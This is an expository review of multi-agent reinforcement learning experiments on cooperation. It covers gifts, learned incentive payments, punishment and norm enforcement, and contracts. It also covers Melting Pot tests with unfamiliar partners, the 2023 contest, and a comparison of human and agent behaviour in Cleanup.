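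Here the designers influence the result through their choice of partners. Weis and colleagues decided that half of all games would be against fixed strategies covering the whole range of possible responses, and that partners would be anonymous. Both ablations confirm that cooperation depends on such choices. It is reasonable to say that reciprocity emerged from selfish learning here, more so than in any of the other experiments with two fixed players and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the agents had only two actions, and each could see exactly what its partner had done in the previous round. These experiments do not show that the same training would lead to cooperation in a game like Cleanup, where an agent must first discover which behavior counts as cooperating and may not see whether its partner is doing it.

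## Experiments that let agents pay, punish or bind one another

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran a public goods experiment in which the groups changed every round, so that no two participants met more than once. Many participants still paid to reduce the earnings of free-riders, although they could not benefit from any improvement in those free-riders' behavior, and contributions rose. Outside the laboratory, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities had kept shared fisheries, forests or irrigation systems productive for generations. These communities made their own rules, and their members watched one another and imposed penalties that started small.

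For punishment to work, people may also need to know what they did wrong. *Punish and Voice*, which compared punishment, messages and sanctions in a public goods game, concludes that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a signal about the norm. Societies also vary widely in their informal rules about how to punish, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, which suggests that people learn those rules as well.

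Researchers have given learning agents similar tools for giving reward to others, taking it from them, and transferring it automatically through contracts. The agents then have to learn when a tool is worth using, unless the designer has decided that for them.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 promises to pay its partner x for cooperating. If the payer cooperates, the partner earns 3 + x by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the payer defects, the partner earns x by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The partner does better by cooperating in both cases when x is above 1. The partner's cooperation raises the payer's payoff by 3 either way, so the payer gains as long as x is below 3.

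The payer still does better by defecting. If it pays 2, it defects and earns 4 − 2 = 2, while its partner cooperates and earns 0 + 2 = 2. Each earns more than the 1 from mutual defection but less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If both players promise to pay, both cooperate, the payments cancel and each earns 3.

Such promises aren't credible in a single round. Once the partner has cooperated, a selfish player gains nothing by paying x, so it keeps its reward. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that voluntary gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. A payment can support cooperation only if it changes what the partner does later, or if something forces the payer to pay.

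### Gifts as ordinary actions

The simplest design adds giving to the list of actions and leaves the rest to learning. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with ten deep Q-networks in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, where agents can also tag one another out of the game for a while. A gift was worth 1, split equally among all agents within range of the giver. The researchers compared three rules:

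- **Zero-sum.** The giver loses as much as the others receive.
- **Fixed budget.** Each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- **Replenishable budget.** Each agent earns 1 to give away for every two apples it collects.

Agents with either kind of budget depleted the apples between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as did agents that couldn't give gifts. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a brief dip and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

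Generosity explains little of this. Early in training the agents acted mostly at random, so they often gave by accident, which lost them reward whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to tag whoever was in front of them to avoid this loss. They were then already good at tagging when apples became scarce and the group needed tagging to limit the number of agents in play. During most of the period when the other groups were short of apples, the agents with gifts fired about a quarter as often as those without, yet kept more competitors out of the game.

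Lupu and Precup disabled both beams and retested the agents at different stages of training to see whether they showed restraint. Zero-sum agents still became greedy, but more slowly than the others, which the researchers attribute to gifts that rewarded restraint. By the end of training, agents under all three rules had almost stopped giving. They couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't favour those who had given before.

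### Learning from what a payment teaches

An ordinary learner credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode. A gift may change the receiver's behaviour only after many learning updates, so the giver sees the cost and misses the benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built an agent called LIO that calculates this delayed benefit. Besides its policy, it has an incentive function, a network that looks at what the others do and decides how much to pay each of them. Training repeats four steps:

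1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the game plus the others' payments.
2. Each receiver updates its policy parameters from θ to θ̂, using a learning rate β.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver moves the parameters η of its incentive function in the direction

(∂θ̂/∂η)(∂J/∂θ̂) − α ∂L/∂η,

where J is the giver's return from the game in the new episode, L is the total it paid in the first episode, and α sets how much that cost counts. The first factor measures how the payment changed what the receiver learned, and the second how that change affected the giver. As in LOLA, the agent differentiates through its partner's learning step, but it influences the partner through payments and so doesn't have to distort its own play.

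In the matrix, if a partner cooperates with probability q and gets x for cooperating, its return has a slope of x − 1 in q, so one update moves q to q + β(x − 1). The giver earns 3 for each unit of q, so raising x by one unit adds 3β to its next return and q to its expected payments. It therefore raises x as long as 3β > αq. If payments counted in full (α = 1) and β were 0.01, the giver would start cutting the payment once its partner cooperated more than 3% of the time. This threshold is so low because the rule counts the benefit for only one episode, although the partner remains more cooperative afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can drive payments to zero before the payments have a measurable effect.

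"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its simulations showed the same result. When a LIO agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate but defected itself, as the payer does in the matrix.

The Escape Room game requires a division of labour. An agent that leaves through a door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only while enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best possible total is 9 for two players when one must pull, and 8 for three players when two must. LIO agents came close to both totals in 20 runs. Ordinary policy-gradient agents ended with a negative total. Adding a "give reward" action helped them in some runs but not in others, which supports the argument that ordinary learning handles such actions badly.

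In two-player Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. They collected far more than selfish or inequity-averse pairs and approached the level of a single controller trained on the joint reward. At several points in training, the eater gave much larger rewards for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, however, it also rewarded misses, probably because its partner no longer missed.

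LIO agents learn whom to pay and for what, but Yang and colleagues made paying easier than it would be between independent parties. They capped payments at 2 or 3, which was high enough to outweigh the cost of cooperating, and receivers could not refuse them. The cost of paying counts only in training the giver's incentive function, not its policy, so policy training treats payments as new reward from outside. A decentralised version estimates the receiver's policy from its behaviour, but still needs the receiver's observations and rewards.

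### Payments when the stakes change

A payment of 1.5 is enough in the matrix, but if all the payoffs become ten times larger, the price of cooperation rises from 1 to 10. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method in which the payment adjusts automatically. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what reward it received. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave from its own.

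If a player keeps exploiting its partner, it reports 4 and the partner, which averages 0, replies −4. The exploiter ends up with 0 and the partner with 4. The two payoffs have changed places:

| Own payoff under DRIVE | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 3 whatever the partner does, and multiplying every payoff by ten or adding a constant doesn't change that.

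Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO, inequity aversion and MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, set to 1 in this comparison. They tested the methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and a 12-player Harvest, with 20 runs each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in the Coin Game and Harvest. The researchers then rescaled rewards during training. One schedule raised them steadily to five times their original size, and another shrank them to about 2%. DRIVE was almost unaffected, apart from brief dips when a wave-shaped schedule took rewards close to zero. MATE got worse in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and LIO maintained its performance only in the four-player Coin Game.

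The exchange in DRIVE is part of the training procedure, so agents don't decide whether to pay. It removes the dilemma from the payoff matrix before learning begins. It also depends on honest reports, since an agent that understates its average imposes an undeserved penalty on the agent that requested the figure. Altmann and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

### Why punishing is itself a public good

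*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes a public goods game in which five players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. A contribution returns 0.6 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.4. If one player's fine turns a free-rider into a contributor, the punisher gains 0.6 per round, but so do three others who gave up nothing to impose it. Each of the four would rather leave the punishing to somebody else, and if they all do, free-riding goes unpunished. The option to punish therefore creates a second dilemma. Envious agents in Harvest overcame this dilemma because their added motive made fining worthwhile.

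Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, avoided it by having the game reward punishers. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gathered berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and from 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry gave that agent only 1 point. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that did so was marked by a colour change that the others could see. Punishing took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target, but an agent that punished a marked agent also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

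Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo, because it took effect too late for them to connect it with the berry. When there was a taboo, they first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became good at punishing marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries.

A third group of populations also had a pointless taboo on a harmless berry. These agents had more chances to practise enforcement and spent less time poisoned throughout training. Some populations with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing indiscriminately, but those with both rules did not. However, having both rules raised total reward only in the middle of training, because each correct punishment reduces the group's total reward by 20 and each mistaken one by 55. The published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*,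 likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can improve welfare indirectly.

These experiments examine how agents learn to enforce a rule, but not why selfish agents would do so, because Köster and colleagues supplied the rules, the marks and the bounty. The useful rule also didn't address a social dilemma, since the poison harmed only the agent that ate it.

### Norms that the group makes up

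Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents develop the rules themselves. Every agent sees a public record of each chance one agent had to punish another, and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. An agent gains intrinsic reward for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for punishing when it doesn't. This solves the second dilemma by rewarding agents for punishing what the group would punish.

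In one of the two test games, 16 agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries of each colour grew faster the more there were of that colour, so the group did best with a single colour, but planting took time away from eating. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted, or turned grey if it had been eating without planting. The other game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grew only if the agents concentrated on removing one kind.

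Groups with the classifier settled on one colour, or one kind of pollution, more often than ordinary learners and earned more, even after subtracting the harm from punishment. The gain came from whom they punished, since the number of punishments stayed the same in the berry game and rose in Cleanup. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early random planting favoured it and the classifier then learned to classify it as approved.

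When the classifier kept learning instead of being frozen after 50 million steps, returns in Cleanup rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop predicting that the group disapproves of it. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw for themselves still beat the baseline, but by less. The agents learn the content of these norms, which makes the norms a better example of emergence than the berry taboos, but the willingness to enforce them is built in. Tang and colleagues found that a similar built-in motive, a reward for punishing in line with the group, led agents in the Coin Game to punish every action and collect no coins.

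### Punishment by formula

Tang and colleagues' own method, APC, gives agents no bonus for punishing. Each agent trains a detector, a network trained to pick out the actions by another player that would hurt the agent most. An action counts as defection if the detector gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. A formula then sets the penalty in proportion to how harmful the action looks, and makes punishment less likely if earlier punishments failed to reduce defection.

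In the public goods game, a free-rider loses δ for each agent that punishes it, and the punishers receive none of what it loses. If all four other agents punish free-riding, contributing yields 0.6 − 1 + 4δ more than free-riding, which is positive when δ exceeds 0.1. In simulations, agents cooperated fully once δ reached 0.3, even when punishing lowered the punisher's payoff by as much as 1.4. When δ was 0.2, they cooperated fully only if punishing lowered the punisher's payoff by no more than 0.4.

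That threshold doesn't include the reward an agent loses by punishing, because the agent loses it whether or not it contributes. The policy chooses only the ordinary actions and the formula determines punishment, so an agent can't avoid this loss by leaving enforcement to others, and the second dilemma doesn't arise. The researchers also set each game's fine to offset the gain from defecting. In the Coin Game, taking the partner's coin earns 1, and the fine is 1.1.

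The agents learn to recognise harm, and this turned out to be essential. The table shows collective reward, before fines and their costs, for the full method and two altered versions.

| Game | Full method | Untrained detector | Always punishes defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift (clearing snow helps everyone) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
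| Foraging (some agents can spoil others' berries) | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The adaptive part that gives the method its name made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It reduced the punisher's losses only against fixed opponents that never responded to punishment. Ordinary selfish learners that were given a punishing action did not learn to cooperate in these games.

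### Contracts

A contract removes the problem of the broken promise. In the design of Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and the rule takes effect only if every agent accepts. Agents remain free to act as they like, but their rewards change according to what they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract might make a defector pay 1.5 to a cooperator:

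| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns. Selfish players should sign the contract, because each will earn 3 with it and 1 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version for Markov games in which everyone sees the full state. If the agents can propose any contract with transfers up to a certain size, total reward is as high as possible in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing its behaviour in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted transfers can be 100 times the biggest reward available in a single step.

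The theorem doesn't cover how the gains from a contract are shared. The proposer can ask for a signing fee that leaves the others exactly as well off as without a contract. In the matrix, the proposer could charge its partner 2, leaving itself with 5 and the partner with 1. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't fix this, because the theorem's guarantee then fails. An agent may use its own proposal to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's.

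The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game in which cars hold up an ambulance. The designers reduced each contract to a single number. In Cleanup, it was a reward of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, with the other agents each contributing a share. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

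Standard training worked in the simple games but often failed in Harvest and Cleanup, because the proposer had to choose contracts before anyone had learned how to behave under them. The researchers therefore spent the first nine-tenths of training on random contracts, then froze the agents' play and trained them only to propose and accept contracts. Agents trained this way reached the highest possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every group size. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, they did about as well as a central controller trained on the total reward, or better, except in two-player Harvest, where there was so much space that selfish agents did best. The controller had to choose everyone's actions at once, which gets harder as groups grow, so matching it doesn't mean the agents found the optimum.

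Agents that could make gifts of the same size did much worse. Commitment is one likely reason, but the contracts also specified which behaviour to pay for, and gifts did not. In Cleanup, the designers had already chosen waste removal as that behaviour, and the agents had to learn what to offer, whether to sign, and who would do the work.

In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the environment enforces every contract by changing the agents' rewards directly. Agents cannot break a contract, and they neither enforce contracts themselves nor give up any reward to have them enforced. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to observe each piece of waste removed or apple picked, work out who was responsible, and collect payment from reluctant agents.

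## Tests with unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents described so far were scored while playing with the partners they had trained with. Over millions of shared steps, a group can develop habits that work only among its own members. In the Cleanup experiment by Hughes and colleagues, two agents in a guilty group of five did most of the cleaning. If new groups of five were drawn at random from such a group, with repeats allowed, about a third of them would have fewer than two cleaners.

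Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers who never test agents with unfamiliar partners can mistake the agents' adaptation to one another for real progress. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so the cars must cope with drivers they have never met, and traffic must still flow if every car behaves as they do.

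### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot is a collection of games with a fixed procedure for testing agents in them:

1. The researcher picks a game, called a substrate, which consists of the map, the objects and the physical rules. Agents can train in it for as long as their designers like, by any method.
2. Training produces the focal population, which is the group of agents under test.
3. The test fills some of the places in the game with focal agents, drawing each one independently, and the rest with background agents, or bots, that the focal agents have never met. A game together with its bots is called a scenario.
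4. Everyone plays without further training, though an agent with memory can still respond to what it sees.
5. The score is the average return of the focal agents. The bots' returns don't count.

Focal agents are the majority in some scenarios (resident mode) and the minority in others (visitor mode). A further test has no bots and fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The test draws each agent independently, so it penalises groups that rely on a fixed division of labour.

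The 2021 version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 has more than 50 games and more than 250 scenarios, and it supports games in which players have different roles.

### One reciprocator in Cleanup

Melting Pot's version of Cleanup has seven players. In one of the 2021 scenarios, six focal agents play with a bot that cleans the river while at least one other player is cleaning, and otherwise looks for apples. It is usually most efficient for two players to clean.

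If no focal agent cleans, the bot doesn't either, and the apples stop growing. If one focal agent cleans, the bot joins it and the other five can eat. A second focal cleaner would bring the total to three, one more than the group needs. The focal agents therefore score best when exactly one of them is cleaning at all times, though not necessarily the same one. The score doesn't measure how the group shares the work. If the cleaner earns nothing and the other five earn 300 each, the score is 250, the same as if all six take turns and earn 250 each.

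A stricter bot cleans only if two others do, so the focal group has to accept three cleaners. Sending a third cleaner back to the orchard is efficient among familiar partners, but a group that has learned to do this does badly with this bot. When one of the two focal cleaners leaves, the bot leaves too, and the remaining agent can't keep up with the waste.

### What the training scores concealed

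Leibo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps per game with three algorithms: A3C, the newer V-MPO, and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. Each algorithm also had a prosocial version, in which players shared their rewards during training and so learned to maximise the group's average return. The table gives the average return of focal agents trained with V-MPO, which did best overall. In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then challenge one another for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

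| Game | Partners | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Those from training | 0 | 189 |
| Cleanup | One bot that cleans if another player does | 66 | 251 |
| Cleanup | Three bots that never clean | 0 | 28 |
| Cleanup | Copies of the same agent | 1 | 14 |
| Harvest | Those from training | 16 | 66 |
| Harvest | Two aggressive, greedy bots among 16 players | 16 | 25 |
| Harvest | Six such bots among 16 players | 16 | 13 |
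| Prisoner's Dilemma | Those from training | 7 | 19 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Seven bots that always cooperate | 21 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 33 | 10 |

Prosocial agents clearly had the best training scores in all three games, but with unfamiliar partners they kept a clear lead only in Cleanup, where selfish agents never learned to clean. In Harvest, two greedy bots were enough to eliminate most of their advantage. Selfish agents had less reward to lose there, since they earned only about half as much as agents that moved at random.

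Across the whole suite, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones in both versions of Melting Pot. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them in the tests. That fits the results in Harvest, but it can't explain why prosocial agents did so badly among seven bots that always cooperate. The scoring rule is probably part of the reason, because a lone visitor is scored only on its own return, while shared reward had trained the agent to value everyone's return equally. The bots' returns don't count toward the score, but they were higher on average when the bots played with prosocial agents.

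Some agents failed even when all their partners were copies of themselves. Prosocial V-MPO agents scored 189 in Cleanup with the group they had trained in, but only 14 with copies. In a game about keeping two cycles of chemical reactions running, the scores of selfish OPRE agents fell from 238 to 1.5 in the same test, because each agent had learned to do one job and leave the rest to others.

The ranking of the algorithms is less informative because it changed between versions. In the 2021 tests, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C last. In version 2.0, A3C, renamed ACB, came first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think the ranking changed mainly because they gave A3C and OPRE a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had.

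The published summaries can also mislead because they rescale each return. The scale usually runs from 0 for random play to 1 for an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario. In the Coin Game, random play loses so many points that every algorithm scores well on this scale, although none learned to cooperate. In some of the cooking games, random agents beat trained ones because the random agents did not obstruct the bots.

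### When exploitation pays

Some scenarios reward exploitation by design. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a visitor among bots that always cooperate scores highest by defecting, even though each defection lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4. In Cleanup, visitors to a group of altruistic bots do best by eating apples and never cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues defend that scenario by arguing that these bots clean whatever happens and rarely eat, so the whole group does best if the visitors eat the apples.

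The result with bots that retaliate is harder to defend. Leibo and colleagues expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until near the end of the game, but selfish A3C agents, which had apparently learned to defect, averaged 52 points, while prosocial ones averaged 9. A visitor that exploits each of the seven bots twice, for 4 points each time, collects 56 points before all of them have reason to retaliate. When the bots retaliated after a single defection, the same calculation gives 28 points, and selfish A3C agents averaged 33. The calculation is rough because the bots also defect against one another, but it suggests that the threat of retaliation was too weak to make cooperation more rewarding than defection.

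In response, the designers also propose reporting the bots' average return and how equally the bots share it, as an indication of how the agents might affect people. They kept the focal agents' return as the main score because it is easy to interpret and works in every game, whereas the total return of all players is always zero in a purely competitive game.

### The Melting Pot Contest

A public contest in 2023 showed how much the choice of main score matters. It attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). Entrants supplied agents for four games: Cleanup, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game and Territory, in which nine players start in separate rooms, claim walls for reward and can permanently eliminate one another. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 others.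 The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting every player's welfare.

Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best of the standard algorithms from *Melting Pot 2.0*. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training agents, and refined the rules by watching how they performed. In Cleanup, its agents walked to a wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest harvested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents collected "defect" tokens whenever they could see any.

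In Territory, the winning agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a stranger and attacked it if it was within reach. Tests with strangers are meant to expose private conventions like this, but this one helped the team win because a test could include several focal agents and only their returns counted.

Another team near the top also wrote rules by hand, but its agents tried to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma until their partners had defected repeatedly. The successful entries that used trained agents relied heavily on changed rewards. In Cleanup, one team rewarded its agents for cleaning and gave each of them the group's average reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rewarded them only for mutual cooperation, which removes the dilemma during training.

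Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents badly off, especially when the teams used hand-written policies. The top two teams also owed their positions to a few games and did very poorly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of welfare. They had assumed that learned agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't accounted for people writing rules to do so.

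Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries to separate cooperative ability from general competence. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, the researchers estimated a value θⱼ for each of seven abilities and a base rate ρ for how well it does when an ability isn't needed. They modelled the entry's expected score in a scenario as the product of seven factors, one for each ability, using θⱼ if the scenario demands the ability and ρ if it doesn't.

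Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones did better on reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't needed. But their estimates come from scores, not observed behaviour, so an entry that did well in a reciprocity scenario by exploiting its partners would be credited with reciprocity. Some labels also applied to few scenarios, so the estimates for them are uncertain.

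### Newer tests

Some results on Melting Pot's games come from tests without strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, reports results from agents trained and tested only on the original games, with one reward shared by all players, because its subject was communication within a team. Slowness has been another obstacle, because the original games run on ordinary processors. Guo and colleagues built the faster versions in SocialJax to remove it.

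The contest's successor used language-model agents in Concordia, a set of text-based social situations. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), some agents did well in particular scenarios, but few did well across different settings and partners.

OpenSocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, makes the physical rules unfamiliar as well. In its version of Cleanup, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Seven of the 16 ordered pairs of tools have distinct effects, so there are 16!/9!, or about 58 million, possible sets of rules. The rules stay fixed for five trials, and agents carry notes from one trial to the next.

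When five different language models played together, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean enough for apples to grow, but doing so lowered its own return. In the version of Harvest they played, one cooperative agent couldn't stop the others from exhausting the apples, because they could take whatever it left. The results come from only three sets of rules per game, so they are weak evidence about how any particular model behaves.

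### Where the strangers come from

Melting Pot's bots are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer decides how a bot should behave, trains it with rewards for that behaviour, and if necessary writes a short program that switches between several trained behaviours, as with the Cleanup reciprocator. The designer then watches 10 to 30 episodes and rejects bots that don't behave as intended.

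Leibo and colleagues chose this method because building new tests by hand takes a lot of work. Training a bot is also easier than training the agents it will test, since its reward can depend on events that focal agents can't observe. But a population of such bots covers only behaviours that somebody thought of and managed to train. The contest organisers suspected that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected, which would have made the partners in them less unfamiliar.

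The method also needs a way to test for abilities that no current agent has. In one version of Harvest, two players must guard the two entrances to a room and trust each other not to take all the apples inside. The designers couldn't train agents to trust each other, so they penalised bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to guard one entrance and pick apples only on its own side. Although the bots learned only to avoid the line, they are reliable partners for an agent that understands trust.

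The designers expect the tests to improve as better learning agents become available to use as bots. Those bots would be more capable, but not necessarily more like the people an agent might meet.

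## Comparison with groups of people

An agent with a motive named after a human one, such as guilt, fairness or reputation, may cooperate for very different reasons from a person. Researchers can test this by having people and agents play the same game. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, using Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Researchers had used Cleanup as a model of human behaviour for years without checking how people play it.

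McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had already described the same experiment. The participants, methods and numerical results are identical, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence, but the interpretation changed. In 2021 the researchers presented the model as an accurate predictor of how human groups coordinate. In 2025 they claimed only that a concern for reputation can reproduce what people did, and said that other motives might too.

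### Cleanup with and without anonymity

The 120 participants came from a psychology department's volunteer pool in London and played in groups of five. After tutorials that called the pollution "dirt" to avoid prompting concern for the environment, each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes. In seven of them, the players were identifiable. Each had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the other seven, the players were anonymous. A player's four companions all looked alike, and the only bar showed the player's own cleaning. Half the groups played the identifiable episodes first. Participants received £15 plus half a penny per point.

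The dilemma they faced was milder than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hughes and colleagues counted a player as a cooperator in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps. Players collected 372 apples on average when all five cooperated and 466 when they free-rode on four cooperators, so they had an incentive to defect out of greed. But a lone cooperator collected 150 apples, more than the 110 that players got when nobody cooperated, so they had no incentive to defect out of fear. These payoffs match the game of Chicken, so even selfish players should do some cleaning.

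### A motive to keep up with the group

The agents received the game's own reward plus an intrinsic reward,

r = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to c, and the total shrinks by 3% per step, so a step of cleaning counts half as much after about 23 steps. The researchers drew α between 2.4 and 3.0 for each agent and β between 0.16 and 0.20. Being behind the average therefore reduces an agent's reward about 15 times as much as being ahead by the same amount.

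The formula resembles inequity aversion but compares work instead of earnings. It comes from competitive altruism, the theory that people try to look more generous than their peers because generosity makes them attractive partners. The small β represents a dislike of being taken advantage of.

Hughes and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition with the policy-gradient algorithm A2C, then tested them in 24 groups of five over seven episodes. In the identifiable condition, every agent received a measure of how much each group member had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to this measure.

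| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of cleaning per group | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Collective return | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Every difference between conditions was statistically significant. Absolute levels cannot be compared between people and agents because the human episodes were twice as long and apples grew at a different rate.

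Both people and agents cleaned more and earned a higher collective return when they were identifiable, but the effect was much larger among agents. Cleaning rose by 18% among people and 41% among agents, and collective return rose by 25% among people and 78% among agents. Anonymous people still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation.

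A modest effect is consistent with other research on people. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 estimates from 117 papers and found a correlation of only 0.14 between being observed and helping others. The correlation was stronger in laboratory studies and when decisions had real consequences, both of which apply to the Cleanup experiment.

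### Taking turns at the river

A group can share the cleaning by dividing the river into territories or by going there at different times. The researchers measured turn-taking from the order in which players entered the river. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every visit and 1 if all five rotate, so that the other four visit before any player returns. The territoriality score is 0 if all players cover the same parts of the river and 1 if their areas don't overlap.

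Both people and agents took turns more and had more overlap between their territories when they were identifiable. Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 29% of the gain in return from identifiability among people and 47% among agents. Nobody varied turn-taking directly, so these percentages don't establish that it caused the gain.

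The average scores don't show that people took turns in a regular order. If each visitor to the river were a random member of the group, the scoring rule would give an average of about 0.6, and people scored 0.58 and 0.62. Identifiable agents scored 0.75, so they were clearly following something closer to a rota. People did share the visits instead of leaving them to one person, and they didn't divide the river.

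Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless somebody else goes to the river, so seeing the cleaner come back is a reliable cue to leave for the river. Learners get no such cue for forming territories. An agent that moves at random will rarely stay in one small area, and five agents will almost never do so at once. People don't start by moving at random, but many video games have taught them to explore the whole map. This plausibly explains why both groups avoided territories, but the experiment didn't test it.

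### A nudge to exploration

The intrinsic reward is never positive, so agents can gain reward only by eating apples. By the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the agents had not developed a preference for altruism. They think the motive encouraged the population to explore behavior that selfish learners would miss, and so to discover that cleaning is worthwhile.

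The formula supports part of this. Early in training, agents clean by accident, and those that clean less than average lose reward. The average can rise because the penalty for cleaning more than average is so small. But the formula doesn't reward cleaning itself, and five agents that never clean incur no penalty.

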